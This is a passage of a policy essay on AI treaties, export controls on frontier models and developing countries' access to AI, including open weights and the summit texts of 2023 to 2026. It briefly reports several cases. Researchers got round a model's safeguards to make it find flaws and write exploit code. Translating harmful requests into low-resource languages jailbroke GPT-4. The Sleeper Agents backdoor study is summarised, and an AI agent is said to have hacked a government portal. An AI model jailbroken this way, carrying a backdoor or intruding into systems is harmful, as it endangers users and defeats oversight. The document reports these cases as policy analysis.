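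Critics objected that deep American and Russian cuts brought no noticeable increase in support for non-proliferation. Knopf replies that non-nuclear states care less about totals than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to give the weapons up, such as ratifying the test ban. That may be true, but it makes it hard to test whether disarmament increases support for non-proliferation, because the nuclear powers have never clearly given such a sign. The political scientists Gartzke and Kroenig found little systematic evidence that nuclear postures and policies affect proliferation. An article in War on the Rocks likewise calls the evidence for a link between disarmament and non-proliferation thin, but argues that treating them separately would be counterproductive.

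Late developers therefore can't count on resentment to make the leaders keep their promises. Resentment might matter more in AI if the leaders needed other countries to report large data centres, trace smuggled chips and admit inspectors, because a resentful government could do all of these slowly.

### The same words in a draft AI treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the 2023 draft whose promise of benefit sharing has no amounts or dates, borrows the NPT's promise almost word for word. Under Article IX, each party undertakes to "pursue in good faith negotiations on effective measures" to stop an AI arms race and prevent any future one. The article omits the NPT's phrase "at an early date" and has no equivalent of disarmament. The draft also doesn't define an AI arms race.

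But the draft would restrain the leaders even without Article IX, because Article II would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above a threshold that starts at 10^24 operations. The leading companies' main models are far above that threshold, so the companies would have to stop using them. This is much harsher on the leaders than the NPT, and harsher than the later draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let old models keep running.

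But the parts of the treaty that would make Article II work are themselves promises to negotiate in good faith, both to create an enforcement agency and to let independent evaluators into the parties' countries. Two governments would settle any dispute over whether either had kept these promises by negotiation or another peaceful method that both accepted, so neither could take the other to court without its agreement. A party could leave on six months' notice. The treaty would take effect after only two ratifications, which need not include the United States or China.

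Article IX would still give a late developer some protection. A leader that refused even to attend talks would be in clear breach, and late developers could complain at the draft's yearly review conferences. If judges ever heard a case, they might follow the 1996 opinion and find a duty to reach a result. But the article would not guarantee an agreement, set a date for one, or provide a remedy if the talks went on for 50 years.

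### Promises that leaders would have reason to keep

A leader that considers only its own interests keeps a promise when

r × P > G

where G is what it gains by breaking the promise, r is the chance that others can prove the breach, and P is what it then loses. Suppose G is 10 and P is 20. If the promise is as vague as Article VI, r might be 10%, and the leader expects to lose only 2 by breaking it. If the promise is precise enough to raise r to 90%, the expected loss is 18 and the leader keeps it. But if P is only 5, the leader breaks even the precise promise. Both r and P were low under Article VI, and the treaty's drafters could have raised each.

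Dates and measurable duties raise r. From January 2028, a treaty might bar any company from using more than 5×10^26 operations in a training run and require inspectors to publish their findings every quarter. A majority vote or the measurement itself would have to establish a breach, because the NPT's consensus rule lets the accused veto the verdict. Leading companies would have to open their data centres to inspectors and risk losing trade secrets. The cap would also go out of date. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement in methods, a run at the cap two years later would produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computation at the start. Leading states accepted Article VI because it gave their critics nothing exact to hold them to, and they might refuse a precise limit for the same reason.

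It also matters who must act first. The NPT requires a new non-nuclear member to have an inspection agreement in force within 18 months, but sets no deadline for disarmament. An AI treaty could reverse this order, so that late developers' duties began only after inspectors had confirmed that the leaders had met theirs. If the leaders defaulted, the late developers would have given up nothing. The drawback is that developers not yet bound by the limit could train freely in the meantime, which is a small risk when they are far behind and a larger one near the frontier. Each leading state would also fear that the other was cheating during that period. To reduce that fear, the United States and China could start on the same day under mutual inspection, and other countries could start two years later.

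Leaders can also lower G by handing over benefits in advance, because they can't save money by withholding what they have already given. They could pay into a fund that they don't control, deliver chips, or deposit model weights with a neutral body. But the amount has to be right from the start. In 1986 the United States set up a $150 million fund to settle claims from its nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. A tribunal there later awarded more than $2 billion, and the money ran out. Even willing governments find it difficult to set up such funds. Members of the nuclear ban treaty agreed in December 2026 to help communities harmed by nuclear tests, but put off creating a trust fund for them, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for using AI agents to carry out treaties, lists enforcing early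 benefit-sharing promises over time among the likely obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

This would require the leaders to spend money and to give up the option of cutting off a recipient that cheated. A recipient could also use delivered chips for forbidden training. Legislatures dislike committing funds years ahead, and even the Montreal Protocol's fund depends on donors agreeing on new contributions every three years.

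Finally, late developers' limits could lapse if the leaders broke their promises, which raises P. Naval treaties between the world wars had similar "escalator" clauses. After Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships above the agreed limit of 35,000 tons, Britain, France and the United States used the clause in 1938 to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. The clause freed them from a rule their rival was ignoring, but it did not stop the arms race.

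A lapse in an AI treaty would also endanger the countries it was meant to protect, since they would share the risk from any dangerous model trained afterward. It would be safer to raise only the late developers' training cap, to the size of the defaulting leader's largest run, and keep the rules on securing weights and reporting incidents. The leaders might still refuse, because one company's violation could free dozens of countries, and a government wanting to escape the treaty could default on purpose.

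A threat to leave works only if the leading states care whether the other country keeps to the limits. Washington might worry if India were free to train large models, but not if Malawi were, because Malawi could not afford to train them. The NPT's non-nuclear members gave up a similar threat in 1995 in return for promises they could not enforce. A poor country with no prospect of reaching the frontier would do better to ask for benefits in advance than for a right to leave.

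## Whether bought access can replace a country's own frontier capability

Most late developers will buy their AI, whatever the leaders promise in a treaty. Defenders of limits can argue that sales are more dependable than promises, because a seller loses revenue if it stops supplying. The leading companies want foreign customers, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States. A country that could rely on such a supplier might lose little by giving up frontier training. But the supplier's own government may interrupt sales, the product may work badly in the country's languages, and some of what frontier developers have is not for sale.

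### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both versions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

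News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes the order, a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any foreign access "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restrictions were necessary. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that many weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, foreigners could get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

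The restrictions ended in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back to a set of American organisations first, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

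In OpenAI's case, access was delayed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, and that American officials had never before asked for such a restriction ahead of a release. OpenAI agreed, but objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including "global partners". Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) dates the general release to 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

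In June, foreign users lost access to a model three days after getting it, and regained access less than three weeks later. Anthropic's older models kept working. A health ministry would probably have noticed nothing, because it would hardly have moved its diagnostic service to such a new model. Network defenders in allied countries lost more, since they had begun to rely on the new models to find weaknesses before attackers did.

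A late developer should worry more about how the government acted than about how long the interruption lasted. The United States had never applied export controls to AI models or their use, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to. The order's legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to foreigners everywhere. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because a customer who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights.

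A court might agree, but a ministry in Nairobi could not plan its clinics around the outcome of an American lawsuit, and Congress could pass a clearer law. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. Advocates of frontier limits generally want the same, which creates some difficulty for them, because a government that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw it from foreigners alone. To prevent that, a law would have to make withdrawal depend on what a model can do and forbid any test of the user's nationality, whereas Lutnick's order made it depend on nationality.

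### When companies choose their customers

Anthropic had restricted access on its own initiative two months earlier, in April. It gave Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, to only about 50 organisations because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic named only 12 of them, mainly American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, and Anthropic later offered it to the European Union. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* reports that finance leaders and central bankers from several other countries, including India, wanted access to the model so they could repair weaknesses in their financial systems.

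Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Those countries include India, according to PoweredByAI's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to 15 Countries, Brings Claude Mythos to India* (2026). Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. Ranking organisations by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, and small countries benefit when the makers of software they use fix it. But by that measure the electricity company of Malawi, a country of about 22 million people, would never rank near the top.

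The restriction has lasted, but it is narrower than it sounds. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the current version is still only for vetted organisations, while the public can use the same underlying model through Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. A foreign school or tax office can therefore use nearly all of the model's capabilities, though a foreign security agency has to apply for the vetted version.

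Companies also exclude whole countries. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused to serve any company controlled by owners in China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operated. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* argues that such geopolitical restrictions are narrowing developing countries' opportunities. Most developing countries are not excluded, but under an ownership rule like Anthropic's, a firm in Jakarta could lose its supplier if a Chinese investor took control of it.

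The clearest case of a sudden cut-off is Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services, and employees lost their email and online meetings. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the service within days. Because the suspension followed from European sanctions, the case suggests that a buyer on good terms with Washington may still lose access to American products.

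China's draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). They would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. A foreign health ministry might need Beijing's approval to install a copy of a restricted model in its own data centre. It could still send questions to a Chinese company's computers, but that form of access is the easiest to withdraw later.

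Chatham House concludes that siding with the United States or China brings a country benefits but does not guarantee it access to the best models in a crisis. The June order supports this conclusion, since Lutnick exempted no ally.

### Languages

Even if a country never loses access to a model, the model may work poorly for the people using it. Developers train on only a fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The UN's scientific panel on AI returned to the problem in a November 2026 brief, which found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Users can also get past a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. Guterres, presenting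 the panel's brief in Barbados, said that the languages in which models perform worse ranged from African languages to Caribbean creoles.

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. For 79% of the requests, at least one of the languages they tried produced a harmful answer, compared with less than 1% in English. The safety gap arose because GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to understand a question, but its developers had done most of their safety training in English. OpenAI has replaced that model many times since, but the UN panel still finds the weakness in some languages.

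A model's poor Hausa gives the nurse in a rural clinic reason to distrust its diagnosis, but it is a weaker reason for Nigeria to train a frontier model, because a Nigerian developer starting from scratch would face the same shortage of Hausa text. Native speakers have to write the missing examples and test the answers. The panel recommends such tests as a way for countries to measure how well a system works for them, whoever trained it. Open weights make it easier to act on the results, because the ministry doesn't have to wait for a supplier.

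The one real advantage of a national developer is that it would care about the country's own languages. A foreign company improves the languages that bring in revenue, and the speakers of a small language in a poor country bring in very little. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". A public programme to adapt open models could meet that need for much less than frontier training costs.

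### Renting and owning

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. But the price of the best model has not fallen. In June 2026, the largest version of GPT-5.6 cost $35 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, about twice what a leading model had cost in January 2025. The smallest version cost $7.

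At the 2025 price, the rural diagnostic service would have cost $360,000 a year. It would cost $700,000 on the largest version of GPT-5.6 or $140,000 on the smallest. A language that the software splits into three times as many tokens as English would triple either bill. Because the supplier charges in dollars, a currency crisis like Nigeria's, in which the price of a dollar in naira tripled between June 2023 and February 2024, would also triple the bill in local currency.

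These are still small sums for a government. One training run the size of the largest known runs of 2025 would cost about $700 million in computing, enough to rent the best version of GPT-5.6 for these clinics for 1,000 years. One run would not be enough to keep up, since the leaders would soon train something larger.

Renting a model looks less cheap once a whole country depends on it. If 20 million people each asked ten questions a day, each as long as the consultations, the smallest version of GPT-5.6 would cost about $510 million a year. Running a mid-sized open model on rented chips might cost about $150 million a year, or a fifth of a cent per question, allowing for inefficiency. At that scale a government has good reason to stop paying per question, but it can do that by downloading a model instead of training one.

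National programmes spend far less than the frontier requires. India's AI mission, approved in 2024, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, or about $250 million a year, to cover chips, data, training, start-ups and models. According to ORF Middle East (2026), companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, more than 2,000 times India's annual budget. In 2023 Singapore, which is much richer per person, committed S$70 million (about US$52 million) to language models for Southeast Asia. Its researchers trained their first models from scratch, then switched to adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

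Singapore's choice suggests that money does the most good when it is spent on putting AI to use. The Center for Global Development says the opportunity within reach is to improve governance and create conditions that let businesses use AI productively. The UN panel likewise finds that countries can build AI capacity without developing frontier models, and that applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. The argument for owning frontier models therefore has to rest on needs other than public services.

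### Open weights as insurance

If the ministry suddenly lost its supplier, about 55,000 consultations a day would stop. If it took three months to choose, install and test a replacement, the ministry would miss almost 5 million consultations. With an open model already running on its own chips, it might switch over in two days and miss 110,000.

An open-weight model would be nearly as good as the closed model it replaced. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

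Cyber defence is harder to insure against a loss of access, because a defender's model has to keep up with the attackers' models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) finds that open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in this area. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* is more optimistic. It cites a test by Aisle, a security company, which gave eight cheap open models the code containing a flaw that Mythos had discovered. All eight detected it, but the test left out much of the difficulty, which lies in searching millions of lines of code without knowing where to look.

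The insurance also requires the ministry to pay for chips that mostly stand idle, keep testing a service it hopes not to need, and trust a model whose training it did not see. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about that than a clinic does.

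The supply of new open models also depends largely on Chinese companies, and therefore on the Chinese government. Its draft export controls would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases, but those releases would still need a licence, which the government could refuse.

Strict frontier limits are the greater threat to this insurance. A model three months behind the leaders is a frontier model by any sensible definition, so a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous frontier models would probably cover it. Suppose such a rule took effect in January 2028, when the best open model was still three months behind. If the leaders continued at today's pace, the gap would grow to 27 months by January 2030. If pacing halved their speed, the gap would equal 15 months of progress at today's pace. If the leaders stopped altogether, it would stay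 at three months. Open weights are therefore good insurance under a halt that binds everyone, but not under a rule that restricts publication while the leaders advance.

Critics could fairly ask that a government that wants to forbid open frontier weights also slow the leaders or arrange some other fallback for the countries that relied on those weights. One compromise would let developers release weights a year after a closed model reached the same level. A year-old model would serve the clinics well, but waiting a year does not make a model safe if it could help someone make a pathogen. The delay helps only if governments use it to prepare, for instance by repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

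The same reasoning applies to keeping Mythos closed. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies, while drawing money and attention away from the weak systems that make attacks so dangerous. A delay of some months is worthwhile if defenders get help during it. A country outside the programme gets some protection from repairs made by others, but has little chance to use the same tools to repair the computer systems in its own hospitals and power stations.

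### Mottley's off switch

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to be able to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency. At the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, she was asked whether her government should have such a "kill switch". She said yes, and that it had to be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, 2026). She also agreed that a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

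A government can easily end its own contracted use of a model, since it can stop sending questions at any time. Ending private use is harder, because a Barbadian bank, for example, may use a model without knowing it, inside software from another supplier. The government would need a law requiring suppliers to list such uses, and the developer would have to block users in Barbados on request. Companies can already block users roughly by location, although users can get around this with a virtual private network.

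Conditions of sale would not stop an agent that Barbados never bought. The system that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI model running on the company's own computers, and only OpenAI, or a government with power over the company, could have turned the model off. Mottley's demand that the company pay is more useful in such a case, if a Barbadian bank could get a judgment enforced in California.

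A country also has to be able to cope with the effects of using the switch. If its hospitals and tax office run on one foreign model, turning that model off does the damage that the government feared from the company or an attacker. Having an open model on standby would make the threat to turn it off more credible. A small country may also struggle to negotiate for the switch. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a supplier could decline to sell there. At the same summit, Emmanuel Macron proposed making market access conditional on AI security principles. Suppliers have more reason to accept such a condition when the European Union imposes it, or when many small countries impose it together.

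### What a customer cannot buy

The limits of bought access are clearest in research. A university can use a rented model to design drugs or prove theorems, but it cannot inspect or change the weights, and it has no access to the stronger models that the leading companies keep for their own work. A national laboratory that trained its own frontier model would also learn how to train the next one, which it could learn only partly from reading papers and adapting other people's weights.

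A model owner's safeguards can be a problem when a country buys access for security work. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but few armed forces would accept it for questions about the weak points of their own networks. A model on their own machines keeps those questions private, but it becomes outdated unless they can replace it.

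A country that buys access to foreign AI also collects less tax. It can charge sales tax on subscriptions and tax the local firms that become more productive, and those taxes may well bring in more than an AI industry would. But treaties usually let it tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or another fixed place of business there. Governments that have tried to tax these companies anyway have met strong resistance. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

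A country with only API access can complain to the provider, but it has little bargaining power unless it can switch to an alternative, such as a working open model. A country with its own frontier model has something that others want, and may be included when the leading states negotiate. Chatham House suggests that middle powers could gain some of that influence by negotiating together, since AI companies want customers' trust and a stable internet. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, doubt that the Global South will unite, because its members' capabilities differ so much.

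Even a country with its own frontier model would not be fully independent. It would probably still import its chips, and a government that can stop the sale of a model can also stop the sale of the next generation of hardware. Owning a frontier model adds little for public services. It adds more for security and bargaining, which depend on a country's position relative to others. For those purposes, a country has to stay near the frontier year after year, and a limit that held everyone back would lower the cost of keeping up as well as forbidding the attempt.

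| National need | API access | Open weights | Sovereign capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Cheap and strong, but weaker in many languages; the owner can withdraw it | Nearly as strong; the country can adapt and keep it, but needs chips and engineers | Little extra benefit at a far higher cost |
| Research | The best models on sale, on the owner's terms | Freedom to study and change a model some months behind | Experience of training new models, and a choice of what to train |
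| Security | Restricted access to the best cyber models; the owner may keep the data | Private use that nobody can end, but the model becomes outdated | Private and up to date, if the country can keep pace and import chips |
| Tax base | Sales tax, and tax on local firms that use AI | The same, plus local hosting and adaptation businesses | The same, plus the developer's profits and salaries, if it finds customers |
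| Bargaining power | Little, unless buyers act together | A credible threat to leave a supplier | Something that other countries want or fear |

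## What developing countries signed and voted for, 2023 to mid-2026

The countries that buy access are the ones to judge whether it is good enough, and both sides claim their support. Defenders of limits cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which India, Kenya and Nigeria joined the leading states in warning of catastrophic harm. Critics cite UN resolutions in which developing countries asked for technology and influence. Between November 2023 and July 2026, these governments adopted or signed nine general texts on AI. The warnings and the requests mostly appear in different texts.

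"Developing country" has no fixed definition. The most practical measure is membership of the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 states that negotiate together at the UN, usually alongside China. The group includes a few rich countries, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including 11 members of the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China and the European Union also joined. About 2.4 billion people live in those 11 countries, so the declaration is not a Western text, although only three of its signatories are African.

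The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, in the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI, which for most of the 11 were foreign companies.

The signatories promised only to identify shared risks, study them, and each make policies that could differ with national circumstances. Nothing in the declaration would slow a training run. The signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but nobody promised to pay for them.

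In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further at the AI Seoul Summit. Ten of the 11 Group of 77 countries signed again, but Brazil and China did not. Under the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), a risk could be severe if a model gave real help to a group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

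The ministers also came closer to accepting a limit than governments did in any of the other texts. They recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from the design, development and use of frontier models in their own jurisdictions. Taken literally, this would require a Kenyan minister to regulate a Kenyan frontier developer, if one ever appeared, although a framework can be a voluntary code. The sentence also covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", which would have excluded the internal OpenAI model that got into Australia's Medicare portal.

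A smaller group had met the day before. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU, and of these only Singapore belongs to the Group of 77. In November 2024, Kenya joined the network of government safety institutes that grew out of this statement. The other developing countries that had recognised the risk in Seoul had no part in the joint work on measuring it.

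### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul ministers had hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contains none. Its signatories praised the safety work of the earlier summits in one sentence and focused mostly on access, jobs, energy use and the danger of market concentration. According to ThePrint, 58 countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the statement did too little on national security.

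India then hosted the first of these summits in a developing country, in February 2026. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* reports that 91 countries and organisations had endorsed the summit's declaration after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined late. About 40 of them belong to the Group of 77, nearly four times as many as at Bletchley. The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel also endorsed it.

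Governments with very different views could agree on this text because it requires very little of them. The version that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety". Its passage on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The signatories recognised that affordable AI resources matter for enabling all countries to develop AI as well as use it, but they only took note of a non-binding charter on the subject. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that some who had hoped for a real shift in AI governance left with mixed feelings.

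Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan and Argentina are not on the list of endorsers. Pakistan's absence is probably due more to its relations with India than to anything in the text. Nigeria had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and it is unclear from the list whether it objected to the New Delhi text or had an unrelated reason for not endorsing it.

### Three resolutions and a compact

Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, whereas the summit hosts chose whom to invite. In March 2024 the United States and 54 other countries, ten of them African, proposed the resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). More than 120 other countries had backed it by the time the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

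According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the American delegate spoke of AI's "existential challenges" when introducing the resolution. The resolution itself contains no language that strong. The risks it lists include wider digital divides, discrimination and lost privacy, and the list ends with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The Assembly did call on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, but this limits only use and would leave a country free to train any model.

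Developing countries got more of what they wanted in the passages on assistance. The Assembly called for financing, training and technology transfer, and for developing countries to have meaningful representation wherever governments discuss AI governance. The technology transfer would be "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology could refuse.

China brought its own resolution that July, with more than 140 sponsors. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that the United States was one of them. The UN has 193 members, so at least 70 countries must have sponsored both texts. In China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), governments acknowledged only that misuse of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges".

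The Chinese text states that UN members "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, which is closer to the ladder-pulling charge than anything else these governments adopted. A treaty that froze the leaders' advantage would be hard to reconcile with that clause. The Assembly also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which China could quote against American chip controls. China's ambassador was then attacking a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. The United States sponsored the resolution anyway, which suggests that it did not expect the wording to oblige it to do anything.

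In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved not to consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the Compact, governments called for risk-based governance of AI, with full and equal representation for developing countries, and for help building AI capacity. They did not mention catastrophic harm. They also decided to create a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue.

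The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) settled the details almost a year later. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from any one country. It has one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country, as does the Dialogue. The panel's annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so its members may describe a danger but not recommend a limit. Like the two 2024 resolutions, the text excludes military AI. It provides no new money, and developing countries that can't afford to send people must rely on voluntary contributions for their travel.

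Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China when the Assembly adopted this resolution, also without a vote. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks without giving up its core priorities, especially capacity-building and meaningful participation (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

### The vote on the panel's members

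When the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts came to the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. It called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

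Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked again for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. Iran said developing countries must be heard, and China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

A recorded vote is better evidence of governments' positions than a consensus, because each government had to take a position that the United States would see, though 72 members did not vote. Those in favour voted for a panel that can't prescribe anything, so their votes show support for having a say in AI governance but don't show how they would vote on a treaty.

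### Geneva and Shanghai, July 2026

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A UN News story, which Global Issues ran as *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), had described it as a discussion of whether AI could benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm". Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

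The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of emerging convergence, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates broadly agreed on:

1. AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build "capacity, not access alone".
2. The need for investment, skills and computing power, because gaps in these decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
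3. Human rights, and above all the protection of children.
4. International cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it.

The four points do not include catastrophic harm. The first bears on the offer to share AI's uses without frontier training, since the delegates wanted more than a subscription to someone else's model. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked governments to back their existing commitments with financing and measurable progress. The summary is the co-chairs' own account, and no government signed it or had a chance to vote against it.

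Ten days later, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Kazakhstan and Russia, signed its founding agreement, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African states. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37. They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

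The ministry describes the organisation's aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" through consultation and shared benefits. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk or limits on anyone's development. Joining doesn't seem to mean taking China's side in everything, since Indonesia signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi as well as Shanghai.

### Ten texts and four questions

In the table, "weak" means governments noted or welcomed something without asking anyone to do it, or left each country to decide what it meant. The WAICO row is based on the Chinese ministry's description of the agreement, and the Geneva row covers the four areas of convergence.

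| Text | Who joined | Recognises catastrophic risk? | Accepts a limit on own development? | Asks for capacity? | Asks for a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Weak | Weak |
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | UN members, without a vote | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Weak | Yes | Weak |
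| China-led resolution, July 2024 | UN members, without a vote | No | No | Yes | Yes |
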